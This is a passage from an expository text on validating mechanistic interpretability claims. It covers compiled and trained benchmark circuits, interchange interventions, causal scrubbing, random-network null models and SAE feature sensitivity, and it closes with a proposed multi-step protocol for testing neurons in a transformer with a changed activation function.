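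But compiled networks are unusually tidy. Most of their weights and activations are zero, their features don't overlap, and each task needs only a small fraction of the activations. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained another network to turn compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same way as the originals. Nobody can do this for ordinary trained transformers, so a method that works on compiled networks may rely on regularities that training doesn't produce.

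In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP. During training, they ran the program and the network on one input, replaced the result of a step in both with its value from another input (an interchange intervention), and rewarded the network for giving the same answer as the program. They also replaced the outputs of heads and MLPs that had no assigned step, and penalised the network if its answer changed.

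The resulting 86 small transformers have weights much like those of ordinarily trained ones. They are also closer to ordinarily trained transformers than compiled ones are in how a standard circuit-finding method behaves on them. Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 of the 86 and found that ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, was clearly better than a method that learns which heads and MLPs to keep. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks, mostly with circuits that researchers had identified by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

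Simple gradient estimates did poorly, probably for the reason McCann gave, that gradients are very small in a fully trained network. Integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. Methods like ACDC may also have an advantage because the networks were trained to respond correctly to interventions.

Unlike language models, each of these networks does only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test SAEs. The built-in circuits may also be inexact. Replacing parts outside the circuit with their average output had no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Zero may be an unrealistic value for those parts, or the network may depend on them in a way that training didn't prevent.

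### Predicting what an intervention will do

In a trained network whose circuit nobody knows, researchers can still use a hypothesis to predict the results of interventions. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that should compute $3x + 2$. Suppose the hypothesis is that node A holds $3x$, the output is A plus 2, and nodes B and C have no effect. Suppose also that the network actually computes

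$$A = 3x, \quad B = x, \quad C = -x, \quad \text{output} = A + B + C + 2.$$

It gives the right answer for every input because B and C cancel. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and we replace some nodes with their values from other inputs. The correct output for this input is 5.

| Replacement | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A from input 4 | 14 | 14 |
| B from input 4 | 5 | 8 |
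| B and C, both from input 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B from input 4, C from input 2 | 5 | 7 |

The first intervention confirms that A has the hypothesised effect. A researcher who tested only A would get perfect results for every pair of inputs and never notice that B and C also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues found the same problem when they trained networks without penalising the effects of unassigned parts. The networks passed every test of the assigned parts, yet some unassigned parts strongly affected their outputs.

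Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests the whole hypothesis at once. The researcher replaces each activation with its value from another input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, then measures how well the network still performs. If a channel is supposed to store only whether a quotation mark is single or double, its value on one double-quoted string should work as well on any other. If a part is supposed to have no effect, the replacement value can come from any input.

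In the example, this means replacing B and C while leaving A alone. The last two rows show that the outcome depends on where the replacement values come from. The hypothesis passes if both nodes take their values from the same input, because they still cancel, but it fails if the values come from different inputs. Similarly, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that switching from one kind of ablation to another can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. It recommends several complementary checks instead of one score.

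Passing such tests doesn't show that a hypothesis is the only correct one. Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that both passed perfectly in one small network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that researchers have found causal explanations that fit networks with random weights. This can happen when the mapping between the hypothesis and the activations is very flexible, because the mapping can then do the computation that the network is supposed to do. So a causal test also needs a random network as a null model.

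Researchers also need to state their predictions before running a test. If they try 20 useless directions and accept any that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate, they have a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Psychologists responded to similar problems by registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Researchers can still explore, which is how most hypotheses arise, but they need to test each hypothesis on data they didn't use to form it.

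New text can also test a description of when a latent fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write passages similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Raters who didn't know the passages' source judged 79% of those that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, only slightly below the 83% for real examples themselves.

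A latent labelled "harmful requests" might fire only on harmful requests and still miss many of them, so editing it would change only some of the cases its label covers. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower on average in larger dictionaries, which is another drawback of trying to find every feature by adding latents.

### A protocol for a changed layer

Each test deals with a different way of being wrong, so passing one says little about the others.

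| Test | What a pass rules out | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random-weight network | The text and the untrained design explain the score | Whether the network uses these units |
| Dictionary with random parts | A largely random dictionary would score as well | Whether another trained dictionary would do equally well |
| Synthetic features | The method fails even when its assumptions hold | Whether real activations meet those assumptions |
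| Built-in circuit | The method fails on simple circuits | Whether it works when training forms the circuit and many tasks share the network |
| Interchange intervention | The chosen unit lacks the predicted effect | Whether other parts matter and whether a rival hypothesis also passes |
| Causal scrubbing | The network needs information that the hypothesis leaves out, on the inputs and replacements tested | Whether other parts cancel and whether a rival hypothesis also passes |

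The following protocol combines these tests with controls from earlier experiments. The combination is new and unpublished, and the numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose a researcher changes the activation function in a small transformer's MLPs and finds two readable neurons in an early layer that resemble the quote detector and the quote-type neuron in Gao and colleagues' sparse model. The researcher claims that the detector determines where a later attention head attends, and that the head copies the type neuron's value forward. A rival description has one unit for double quotes and another for single quotes. The detector is the sum of these units and the type neuron is their difference, so both descriptions reconstruct the activations equally well.

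1. Write down both hypotheses, the interventions to run and the result that would count as failure. Set aside text that played no part in finding the neurons.

2. Train ordinary models that differ only in the activation function, and compare models with the same loss. If the new function needs an extra normalisation step, some of the ordinary models should have that step as well.

3. Train at least five seeds of each design. With three seeds each, there are only 20 ways to divide the six models into two groups, so even if every changed model beats every ordinary one, the probability of this happening by luck is 5%. With five seeds each, it is 1 in 252. Match neurons across seeds by when they fire and what they do, because their numbering is arbitrary.

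4. Measure readability in random-weight versions of both designs. Suppose 55% of neurons are readable in the trained changed models and 35% in the trained ordinary ones, while the random versions score 25% and 10%. The changed design leads by 20 points after training, but it already leads by 15 without any training, so learning explains at most a small part of the difference.

5. Build random versions of the basis. If the units came from an SAE, train one with random directions and another with a random encoder. If they are neurons, rotate the activations at random and score the new axes in the same way. Run any search for the best unit again in each version, since the researcher also searched for the best neurons.

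6. Test the causal predictions on the text set aside. Give the type neuron its value from a single-quoted string while the model reads a double-quoted one. The closing quote should change, but the head should still attend to the opening quote. Then give the detector its value from an ordinary word. The head should stop attending to the quote, although the type neuron still holds the right value. If the rival description were right about what the head reads, changing one of its units would affect one kind of quote and leave the other alone. Vary the other neurons too, separately and together, and repeat the tests with more than one kind of replacement.

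7. Look for the same division in the ordinary models, after their training has finished. Use one set of texts to fit a linear map from the changed model's two neurons to directions in an ordinary model, then repeat the interventions along those directions on new text. For comparison, fit the same kind of map from a changed model with random weights.

In the last step, changing the closing quote would be weak evidence, as it was in Gao and colleagues' bridge tests. It would be much stronger evidence if one direction controlled where the ordinary model attends and the other controlled what it copies. If this happens only in the changed models, the redesign probably created the division into two units, although a linear map could also miss a division that the ordinary models represent in a more complicated way.
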